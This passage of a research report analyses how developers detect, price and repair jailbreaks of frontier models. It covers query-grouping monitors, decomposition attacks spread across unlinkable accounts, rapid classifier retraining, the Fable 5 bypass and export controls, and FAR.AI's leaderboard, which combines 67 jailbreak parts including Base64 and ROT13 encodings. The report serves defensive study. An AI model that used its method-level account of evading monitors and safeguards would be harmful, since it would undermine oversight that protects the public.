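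The improvement against the ordinary attacks is still useful, since redesigning an attack takes skill and effort. The exact percentages will not carry over to a commercial service, because Sabolić and colleagues used general-purpose models with instructions rather than classifiers trained for this task. They also counted a request as successful if it got past the safeguards, without checking the answer.

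Brown and colleagues found some evidence that grouping also helps against human-written jailbreaks. Six testers attacked the researchers' monitor for two months under 1,159 user identities. The monitor, designed for divided cyberattacks, also caught ordinary jailbreaks because testers reused versions of the same prompt across sessions and accounts.

MetaCipher and bijection learning also keep the same prompt structure when the cipher changes, so an attacker's queries might fall into one group even if no classifier could read the enciphered part. This remains a guess, because the main experiments in these two papers did not involve ciphers. An embedding model might also group all Base64 text together because it looks alike, which would mix an attacker's queries with those of programmers.

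Grouping queries is less useful once the attacker has finished searching for a jailbreak. Someone who already has a working jailbreak, perhaps from another person, may succeed on their first query, before the monitor has anything to compare it with. A group can form only if they, or others with the same jailbreak, keep using it.

### False positives

Wrongly flagging a group of queries affects more people than wrongly flagging one query, because the system then keeps blocking harmless queries that resemble the group. In Sabolić and colleagues' test, the monitor blocked 3.5% of harmless queries, compared with 0.35% for the ordinary classifier alone. At those rates, a service with a million harmless queries a day would refuse 35,000 of them instead of 3,500. At the 0.05% rate that Anthropic reports, it would refuse at most 500.

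The higher rate also makes attack success harder to compare, because a stricter single-query classifier that blocked 3.5% of harmless queries would have stopped some of the attacks too. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that a service can tolerate stopping or escalating only a small fraction of harmless traffic, and therefore treats the share of attacks caught at a chosen false positive rate as a key measure.

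Brown and colleagues did compare monitors in this way and found a smaller advantage. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and 1.47% of harmless conversations blocked, their monitor caught 65.8% of divided attacks, while the best ordinary monitor caught 55%. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, their monitor caught more than 80% but blocked 2% to 3% of harmless conversations. Real services handle far more harmless traffic than either test included, so the advantage could be even smaller.

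Sending suspicious groups to a second check instead of blocking them outright would reduce false positives but give an attacker more time to keep searching. Sabolić and colleagues did not measure what their monitor costs to run.

### Attackers with many accounts

A monitor that groups queries by content can still catch an attacker who changes accounts, but this is harder when the content reveals little about the attacker's aim. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, studied attackers who split a forbidden task into requests that ordinary users also make, send them from accounts the service cannot connect, and combine the answers elsewhere. They allowed each defence to block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same information and 0.5% of unrelated ones. All ten defences they tested either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded those limits.

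They conclude that an effective defence needs more evidence, such as a reliable way to link accounts to people, or a cost for opening new ones. Cipher jailbreaks are somewhat easier to detect because each query contains the whole harmful request, which a monitor can find if it can read the cipher. If it can't, it has to rely on the prompt around the cipher, the number of blocks and any available information about the account. Better identity checks would add to that account information, but they also exclude people who can't or don't want to prove who they are.

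### Privacy

A service has to keep queries to compare them over time. This conflicts with zero data retention, in which a developer does not keep a business customer's prompts or the model's answers. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, on June 9, 2026, the company began keeping such data from its most capable models, including Fable 5, for 30 days. One of its stated reasons was jailbreak searches that send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt. The policy did not affect ordinary consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept.

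Anthropic staff have no access to the data by default. A small group of approved reviewers can examine flagged conversations, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the retention policy still led companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use of the models.

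Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since looked for ways to monitor activity over time without holding the data themselves. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced a system called Private Safety Processing. The data stays on the customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys the customer holds. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) explains that OpenAI receives only a narrow safety signal, not the prompts or answers.

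Anthropic followed in September with *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which describes a system that lets business customers keep the data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software analyses recent traffic for signs of serious misuse and sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. The system entered public testing in November, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*.

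This arrangement suits a bank that wants to know if someone has stolen an employee's login. It offers less protection if the customer is the attacker, since the warnings go to the customer. Separate storage could also make it harder to catch someone who spreads a search for jailbreaks over several companies' accounts, unless the developer can compare activity between them.

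## Repairing safeguards after a jailbreak: rapid response and Claude Fable 5

Developers can detect a jailbreak through monitoring, but someone then has to repair the safeguard. The value of a repair depends on how long it takes and how many related attacks it stops.

### Retraining a filter from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, started from the fact that people had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of release. They proposed that developers should expect this, watch for new jailbreaks and block each whole class after seeing a few examples. Their most effective method works as follows:

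1. The developer observes at least one successful attack of a given kind.
2. A language model summarises the attack's strategy and writes about 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests.
3. The developer retrains an input classifier on the imitations and an equal number of harmless prompts.
4. The developer resets the classifier's threshold to keep the refusal rate where it was before.

The researchers tested this on six kinds of attack against GPT-4o and two small open models, with Meta's Llama Guard 2 as the classifier. Each kind of attack had a version used to retrain the classifier and a variant held out from retraining. For the cipher attack, which came from CipherChat, the retraining version used letter shifts or ASCII codes (a standard number for each character), and the held-out variant used Morse code. Retraining on one example of each kind of attack reduced the attack success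 rate by 99.6% on the versions used in retraining and 93.6% on the held-out variants.

These are averages over all six kinds of attack, so the repair may have worked less well on Morse. But it can't have been very much worse. Across the seen and unseen versions together, the average success rate after retraining was about 1.3%. Morse was one of twelve test sets, so even if every remaining success had come from it, the success rate on Morse would have been only about

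12 × 1.3% ≈ 16%

This success may be partly due to the two small target models, which probably could not read much Morse in the first place. The classifier may also have learned to recognise the prompt that CipherChat wraps around every cipher, and that would not stop an attacker who rewrote the prompt.

The imitations made a large difference. When Peng and colleagues retrained the classifier on the observed attacks alone, the average attack success rate was 12%. But some imitations were faulty. In one cipher example, the text decoded properly but the request was too muddled to be clearly harmful. A developer who has identified a cipher could avoid this by using a simple program to encipher ordinary harmful requests.

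The researchers also had a language model write search patterns to match the attacks. Given a single example, the model wrote patterns that reduced the success of seen attacks more than fifteenfold but were considerably less effective on unseen variants.

These repairs depend on the developer recognising a successful jailbreak afterwards, which is harder when the exchange is in a cipher that nobody has decoded. Peng and colleagues also say that rapid response alone may be inadequate where a single answer could cause serious harm. It works better when the attacker needs many exchanges, because the developer has time to step in. They did not test it against attackers who knew how the repair worked.

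### Faster repairs in later systems

Later researchers tried to automate the discovery of new attacks as well. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, first showed the size of the gap: Llama Guard blocked 72% of 100 harmful requests in plain text but only 12% of them in Base64. Their own classifier represents each input as a list of numbers, f, and measures how far it lies from the average safe or unsafe training prompt, μ:

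distance = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here Σ describes how the numbers normally vary together. An input far from both averages counts as unfamiliar and triggers an update. The classifier recognised 95.5% of unfamiliar jailbreaks and needed a median of two update steps to reach its best performance on each new attack, though one attack took 38.

This approach suits ciphers because enciphered text looks unlike ordinary prose. But a programmer's harmless Base64 looks unusual too, so someone still has to determine which unfamiliar inputs are harmful. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) proposes retraining a detector on its own labels to avoid the cost of human labelling. This could fail with ciphers because a detector that can't read an attack may label it harmless and then be retrained on that error.

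A developer can also generate new attacks instead of waiting for them. *DARWIN* (2026) continually trains a classifier against an attacker that keeps developing new strategies. The classifier caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe inputs across nine benchmarks, although that figure means little without the false positive rate.

The best evidence on speed comes from a classifier that Sangfor, a Chinese security company, sells to businesses. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company updates it. Staff used to spend 40 to 90 hours on each new threat and could handle three or four a month. An automated system now takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human effort. In two months it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over.

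The system needs at least 30 examples of a new jailbreak technique. A language model works out the technique's rewriting rules and applies them to existing harmful and harmless requests, which gives about 4,000 training examples. The harmless ones teach the classifier not to block a request just because it uses the technique. Ming and colleagues report on techniques that use classical Chinese, role-play and mathematical notation. None of these is a conventional cipher, but the same procedure would work for one.

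The update begins only after Sangfor's security staff have confirmed the threat. They still collect new jailbreak techniques themselves, from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums, because Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection of new techniques unreliable. The repair could therefore come much more than a day after an attacker's first success.

### Export controls on Claude Fable 5

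In June 2026, Anthropic had to repair a safeguard while the US government was keeping its newest models off the market. The researchers whose bypass led to this used ordinary language and readable computer code rather than a cipher, but the case is still the best-documented recent example of a major developer repairing a safeguard under pressure.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public |
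| June 11 | Amazon tells US officials about a bypass |
| June 12 | The government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends access |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. In the month before the launch, the company doubled the staff working on safeguards for Fable 5.

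According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. That evening they sent an order barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off access for everyone. On June 26, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that there were more than 100 of them.

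Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it repaired the code when they asked it to. They then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several manual steps.

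Anthropic adds that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. The two accounts are compatible, because one way to test a repair is to try to trigger the original flaw.

### The dispute over severity

The government treated the bypass as a threat to national security. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose such a threat because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. According to S&P Global (2026), Commerce undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

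Anthropic objected that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding narrow and argued that recalling models over such a finding would halt almost all new releases across the industry.

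Moussouris, whose company Luta Security sells help with managing software flaws, denied that it was a bypass. She argues that defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. In her view, Anthropic couldn't remove this ability without making the model worse at defence.

The comparison with weaker models is strong evidence that this particular bypass did little harm. It doesn't settle whether similar requests could unlock abilities that only Fable 5 has, which would better explain the officials' alarm. On that question, it is reassuring that testers spent thousands of hours before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, and that *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported none below an estimated cost of $14,000 in late July. But most of the public detail about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic and an expert Anthropic chose to consult.

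### A scale for jailbreak severity

Part of the problem was that companies and governments had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported its publication on July 3. The draft covers cybersecurity and scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

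| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | The output significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works within a try or two |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find | It is already public |

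The sum of the scores determines a provisional Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the provisional level but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores.

Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it that month, before any other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

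Under this rule, Amazon's finding would also score zero or close to it, if Anthropic's account is right. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale that gives this result, although Amazon, which reported the bypass, is helping to write the scale. Comparing a jailbreak with the available alternatives is also reasonable, because an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere does not need the jailbreak.

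None of the four criteria measures how easily an attacker could change the technique after a repair. A jailbreak that depends on one cipher could therefore get the same score as a framework with thousands, if both currently work on the same tasks. The draft partly allows for this, since assessors may raise the level when a jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability that would take a long time to patch. A model's ability to read ciphers seems to be such a capability.

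### What the repair blocked and what it cost

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The controls lasted 18 days, but that period also included negotiations and a review of the evidence, so the repair may have taken less time. Anthropic says government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong.

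The 99% figure applies to the specific technique Amazon reported, so it is comparable to Peng and colleagues' result on seen attacks. An attacker who varied the technique might succeed more often.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris argues in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this is exactly the work defenders do, and that attackers can use other models. Without a figure for the increase, it is hard to judge whether the repair was worth the extra false alarms. If the bypass offered nothing beyond what weaker models provide, blocking it brought little security benefit.

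A later repair made the safeguards less restrictive. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked because it believed the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on August 7, describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it. In testing, the retrained classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

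People can now ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results or explain symptoms with far fewer interruptions. The classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the model is not yet usable for professional research in biology. Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests.

The biology repair shows that a developer can start with a very broad block and narrow it later. For a new cipher, the developer could block everything in that cipher at once and then retrain the classifier to let harmless uses through. Harmless users would be blocked in the meantime, and in the biology case they waited almost two months.

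Any repair depends on someone reporting the problem. After the June episode, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* praises the channel for letting researchers publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, but notes that the channel pays nothing and does not cover other kinds of jailbreak, such as those for biological weapons. Most developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes altogether.

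### A public jailbreak that nobody fixed

Some developers leave known jailbreaks unrepaired. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, for the research organisation FAR.AI (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). The model refused every harmful request they made directly. They then tried a jailbreak from social media that had been written for the model's predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked on every request without changes and took about 15 minutes of effort.

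This jailbreak was not a cipher either. The researchers developed two other jailbreaks themselves, in 45 and 150 minutes, and these succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

Struppek and colleagues ran their tests through DeepSeek's own hosted service, where the company could have added a filter, so the difficulty of patching downloaded copies, which they stress, doesn't fully explain this failure. DeepSeek could also have trained the new model against a jailbreak that was already public. Retraining a classifier on one known prompt is one of the easiest repairs, so the result reflects the developer's priorities more than any technical difficulty.

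### Blocking a technique and blocking its class

A filter that recognised a single public prompt would block one technique. Blocking the whole class would also require stopping new prompts that work on the same principle. Blocking the technique may be enough against an attacker who only copies what others have posted. But an attacker with a modular framework can replace the blocked cipher immediately, so the repair has to cover ciphers the developer has not seen.

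Huang's library of 20 transformations gives 7,240 chains without repeats. Sangfor's system handled about seven new threats a month. At that rate, a developer who blocked one chain at a time would need

7,240 / 7 ≈ 1,034 months

or about 86 years. Making each repair twice as fast would still leave 43 years of work. But if each repair blocked half the chains that still worked, 13 repairs would be enough, because 7,240 / 2¹³ is less than one. At one repair a day, that is about two weeks. Even the 4 × 10²⁶ alphabets available to bijection learning would take only 89 such repairs.

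The halving figure is invented, and real repairs would probably become less effective as the easier ciphers disappeared. An attacker could also add a new cipher family in the meantime. The calculation still shows why a repair's breadth matters much more than its speed when attackers can replace the cipher.

To find out whether a repair covers a class, a developer has to test it on ciphers left out of the retraining, as Peng and colleagues did with Morse. Changing the prompt around the cipher would also help, because otherwise a classifier that had only memorised the prompt could pass.

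A broad repair can also block more harmless requests. With Fable 5, the requests that revealed flaws were almost identical to ones programmers make every day, so even a repair aimed at one technique affected ordinary users. Blocking secret alphabets would inconvenience far fewer people than blocking Base64.

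## The AI Security Leaderboard: the price of finding a jailbreak

A developer needs a steady supply of new attacks to test whether a repair covers a whole class of them, and a modular framework can provide that supply. In July 2026, FAR.AI used such a framework to compare models from four companies. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak against each model.

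### Known jailbreaks in 67 parts

The researchers collected jailbreak techniques from papers, code repositories and online forums, added a few of their own, and split them into 67 parts. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for instance inside a role-play. Another 21 add something to the prompt, such as an appeal to authority. Seventeen change the form of the text, and the last six are fixed follow-up messages. The researchers adapted most of the parts instead of copying them, because developers tend to block prompts that have circulated widely.

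Encodings are among the 17 parts that change the form of the text, along with methods such as turning words into a picture. The encodings include Base64, ROT13 and lookalike letters. An attack contains at most one of these 17 parts, because Timm and colleagues found that chaining them tends to produce prompts the model cannot parse. If all the other parts could be combined freely, the number of possible attacks would be

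23 × 2²¹ × 18 × 7 ≈ 6 billion

The 2²¹ comes from including or leaving out each of the 21 additions. The 18 includes the option of not changing the form, and the 7 includes the option of no follow-up. Hundreds of millions of combinations remain after the researchers exclude incompatible ones.

Encodings and the other changes of form multiply the total by only 18. Most of the variety comes from the rest of the prompt, whereas in bijection learning almost all of it comes from the cipher. The leaderboard therefore tests safeguards against varied prompts, some of them enciphered, more than against unfamiliar ciphers. The public version also withholds which parts worked best, so readers cannot tell how much the encodings contributed.

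The researchers tested 1,500 combinations. Software drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Each combination went through up to three rounds in each domain:

1. The software tries it on eight requests and keeps it if at least four succeed.
2. It tries the survivors on 24 new requests and keeps those that succeed on at least half.
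3. It runs the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the domain. A combination counts as a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least 75%.

The first round discards most failures at little cost. By the binomial formula, a combination that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of passing the round, and one that works on 20% has a 6% chance.

### From search spending to a price

The headline price is a simple average:

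cost per universal jailbreak = total spending on the search / number of universal jailbreaks found

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester spends $3,000 trying 1,000 combinations on one model and finds 20 universal jailbreaks. The price is $3,000 / 20 = $150 per jailbreak.

If the same search on a second model finds none, the formula would divide by zero. The tester can still work out how common universal jailbreaks could be without the search finding any. If a share p of all combinations worked, the chance of missing them 1,000 times in a row would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the tester can be 95% confident that p is no higher. At $3 a combination, an attacker searching at random would then spend an average of at least

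$3 / 0.003 = $1,000

This bound is a third of what the tester spent. A search ten times as large that also found nothing would raise the bound tenfold, even though the model had not changed.

The bound also applies only to the average cost. If p were exactly 0.3%, an attacker would still have a 26% chance of finding a jailbreak within the first 100 combinations, for $300 or less. Timm and colleagues overstate what the calculation proves when they say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least the bound.

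They also offer a more elaborate estimate for a careful attacker who needs only one jailbreak. This attacker screens each combination on eight requests and then confirms the promising ones on about 100. Roughly,

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × correction for near-copies

The last term raises the price when the successful jailbreaks are minor variations on one idea. This adjustment is questionable for an attacker who picks combinations at random, since they are as likely to find one of ten near-copies as one of ten distinct jailbreaks. The similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to block all ten near-copies with one fix.

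### What FAR.AI found

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert-designed combinations | Simple average price | Careful attacker's cost, by domain, excluding biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |
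| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |

Grok and Gemini were clearly much easier to jailbreak than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and this held whichever assumptions the researchers varied. The test cannot rank Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol because both have the same lower bound. Two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also yielded no universal jailbreaks.

The size of the gap is less certain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's launch statement, contrasts $58 with more than $14,000, but the first figure is a simple average and the second comes from the more elaborate method. Using the elaborate method for both, the lower bound for the two stronger models is about 87 times Grok's median cost across the five domains and 36 times Gemini's. The real gap could be much larger, since nobody knows how far the stronger models' costs exceed that bound.

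The launch statement also describes $58 as enough for an attack that works in every domain FAR.AI tested, but the technical results contradict this. A jailbreak counted if it was universal in a single domain, and none was universal in biology against Grok 4.5. The method of estimating cost also changes which domain looks weakest. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain to jailbreak by the simple average, at $24, but the most expensive of its four vulnerable domains by the careful attacker's estimate, at $206.

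No combination was universal in biology against any of the four models. One likely reason is that all four companies' services blocked at least 80% of plain biology requests before the model could respond. Google's service blocked nearly all of these but none of the plain requests about cyberattacks, explosives or nuclear weapons, and Gemini was vulnerable in all three domains. Other defences can also be effective. OpenAI's service let through almost all the plain chemical requests, but GPT-5.6 Sol still yielded no universal jailbreak.

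Errors by the automatic judge may also have contributed. Compared with human labels on 600 replies, it wrongly accepted only 2.3% of the failures but missed 23.6% of the successes. If it missed that share for every jailbreak, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology it missed a third of the successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score about 67% on average and fail. The judge probably misses fewer successes when a jailbreak is strong and the replies are less borderline, and Grok 4.3, the previous version, had ten universal jailbreaks in biology. Still, the zeros in biology are weaker evidence than those in cyber, where the judge missed only 11% of successes.

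Fable 5's biology result has another weakness. FAR.AI tested the model in July, before Anthropic narrowed its block on biology questions, and the leaderboard does not penalise a model for refusing harmless requests.

### How much an expert adds

The expert's combinations produced six times as many universal jailbreaks as the random ones against Grok and 13 times as many against Gemini, from half as many candidates. Their success rate was 77% on Grok and 46% on Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% for the random combinations.

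The price per jailbreak would fall by less than that, because promising combinations cost more to test, as they reach the later rounds, and FAR.AI's prices leave out the expert's time. The expert also seems to have exploited the same weaknesses as random search, but more effectively, instead of finding new ones, since the same domains were easiest for both. Neither random search nor the expert, choosing from the same 67 parts, found a universal jailbreak against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

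### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published the leaderboard together with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet the standard, a developer must ensure that no known or easily found combination of the listed techniques works reliably against a model to get detailed help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. FAR.AI considers this reasonable because other developers already use the necessary defences. A model that passes may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

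Timm and colleagues recommend filters that can read common encodings such as Base64 and ROT13, probes on the model's activations, and monitoring of the model's private reasoning. Monitoring the reasoning could be particularly useful against ciphers, because a model may work out its answer in plain language, which a monitor can read, before enciphering it.

Developers can also train their models against a fixed list of techniques. FAR.AI encourages this and suggests that its toolkit could generate millions of training examples. But a model trained on those examples might pass the test and still be vulnerable to a cipher that isn't on the list. Future versions of the standard will need new techniques if a pass is to remain evidence of security.

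### Expert hours and success rates

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Davies, who leads this work, describes such a jailbreak as a recipe for consistently getting accurate harmful information over many exchanges. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the team had broken every system it tested. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time rose 42-fold within six months, from ten minutes to seven hours.

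More capable models were not much harder to break. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, which supports Davies's view that the gains came from developers' investment in safeguards. FAR.AI similarly attributes its two strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences.

A later revision of *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco's June 2026 study, provides a third measure, the share of harmful requests that an automated attack gets a model to answer. The revision adds Claude Fable 5.1 and compares three models under the original tree search and a second attack, which rewrites each request once to make it persuasive, without seeing any reply.

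| Model | Tree search | Persuasive rewriting | Both attacks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.5% | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5.0% | 0.4% | 2.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.8% | 7.6% | 8.2% |

The newest of the three models was the least robust, although Franco used a different attacking model against it, so the exact increase is uncertain. Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 under tree search mostly because it answered less often. It replied to 56% of all attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. When the models replied to a tree-search attempt, the attack succeeded about 10% of the time on both. A missing answer is as useless to an attacker as a refusal, but the result suggests that Fable 5 is not much harder to jailbreak than Opus 4.8 when it does reply.

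### Why the three measures have no common scale

| Measure | Attacker | What counts as success | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Leaderboard | Software combining fixed parts | One technique works on at least 75% of a domain's requests | Dollars of model use |
| UK AI Security Institute | Experts who learn from each reply | One technique supports a long harmful process | Hours of work |
| Franco's study | A model that rewrites each request separately | One reply that at least four of five judge models call harmful | Share of requests |

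FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak against Opus 4.8, yet Franco's tree search got harmful answers to 8.5% of requests. Both can be true because the search writes a new prompt for every request, and a prompt that works on one may fail on nearly all the others.

The requests differ too. Franco's collection includes insults and bad legal advice as well as serious crimes, whereas FAR.AI's covers only weapons and cyberattacks. On the cybersecurity requests alone, Franco's two attacks together succeeded 9.2% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.3% against Fable 5. The leaderboard shows no difference between the two models because it has no universal jailbreak for either.

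Converting expert hours to dollars would not make them comparable to the leaderboard's figures. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, a seven-hour jailbreak would cost $1,400, a tenth of the leaderboard's lower bound for its strongest models. But an expert adapts to the model's replies, while a program recombines fixed parts, so jailbreaking the same model could cost $1,400 by the first method and more than $14,000 by the second.

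The three measures could still agree on which models are stronger. Running all three on the same models in the same month would test this directly.

### Newer models

All four models on the launch leaderboard have newer successors, and FAR.AI says it will add new releases as they appear. Gray Swan, a company that runs public jailbreaking competitions, covers some current models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It estimates that a single attempt at a chemical weapons jailbreak has a 1.4% chance of success against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would have about a 50% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra. However, these jailbreaks are not necessarily universal, and the figures cannot be converted into FAR.AI's prices.

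Rankings can change quickly. The security company F5 (2026) ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in its own index in August, in line with FAR.AI's results. In a later edition, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 High is third. F5 sells security products and uses its own tests, so the later ranking does not prove that Grok would now do well on FAR.AI's tests. Still, the change is a good reason not to judge a developer's current models by a price from July.

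Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that also measures whether models answer harmless requests. A filter that blocks most biology questions would do well on FAR.AI's leaderboard, but this index could show how often it blocks ordinary users' harmless requests.

### What the price leaves out

FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which rules out MetaCipher and SEAL. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, acknowledges in Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that this was not the hardest possible test. The $14,200 bound is therefore a poor guide to the cost of adaptive attacks. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, for example, needed only about $330 of queries against an earlier safeguard, not counting the research behind the attack.

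FAR.AI also held back some attacks, which prevents developers from preparing for them but made the test easier than it could have been. However, the price assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Someone starting from nothing would have to build one and might lose accounts while doing so.

The price covers finding a jailbreak but not using it. If 1,000 people shared a jailbreak that cost $278 to find, the cost would be about 28 cents per person. If the developer blocked it the next day, the finder would have paid $278 for a few hours of use. Two models with the same price could therefore carry very different risks, depending on how quickly their developers learn of a jailbreak and how many similar jailbreaks a fix also blocks.

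The price of finding a jailbreak also doesn't reflect the value of the answers, since FAR.AI did not check their accuracy. Timm and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues' work as evidence that the jailbreak tax disappears in more capable models. It nearly does for many jailbreaks, but not for the complex ciphers most likely to get past Anthropic's classifier. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed rating jailbreaks by the capability they provide, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. Such a rating would cover much of what the price leaves out.

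### Whether the weakest model sets the risk

FAR.AI argues that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model, because an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try another. The argument is sound if the models are interchangeable for the attacker's purpose. A more precise version takes capability into account:

price of help with a task = lowest jailbreak cost among the models able to do the task

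Suppose that Grok and Fable 5 can both help with one cyberattack, but only Fable 5 can help with a harder one. An attacker could get help with the first by finding a jailbreak for Grok, at a cost of about $58, however good Fable 5's safeguards are. Getting help with the second would require a jailbreak for Fable 5, which costs more than $14,000. The model with the weakest safeguards sets the risk only for tasks it can do, so strong safeguards on the most capable model remain valuable for tasks the others can't do.

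The June dispute over Fable 5 was mainly about this distinction. Anthropic pointed to what weaker models could already do, while officials pointed to what only Anthropic's newest models could do.

The leaderboard also leaves out models with downloadable weights, which may be the easiest to jailbreak. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested one such model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, for FAR.AI. It gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests, but on up to 99.4% with one short, reusable bypass. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) also reports that open-weight models did worst in Gray Swan's tests. By FAR.AI's reasoning, bringing Grok and Gemini up to Fable 5's level would do little to stop an attacker who can already use Kimi for the same task.

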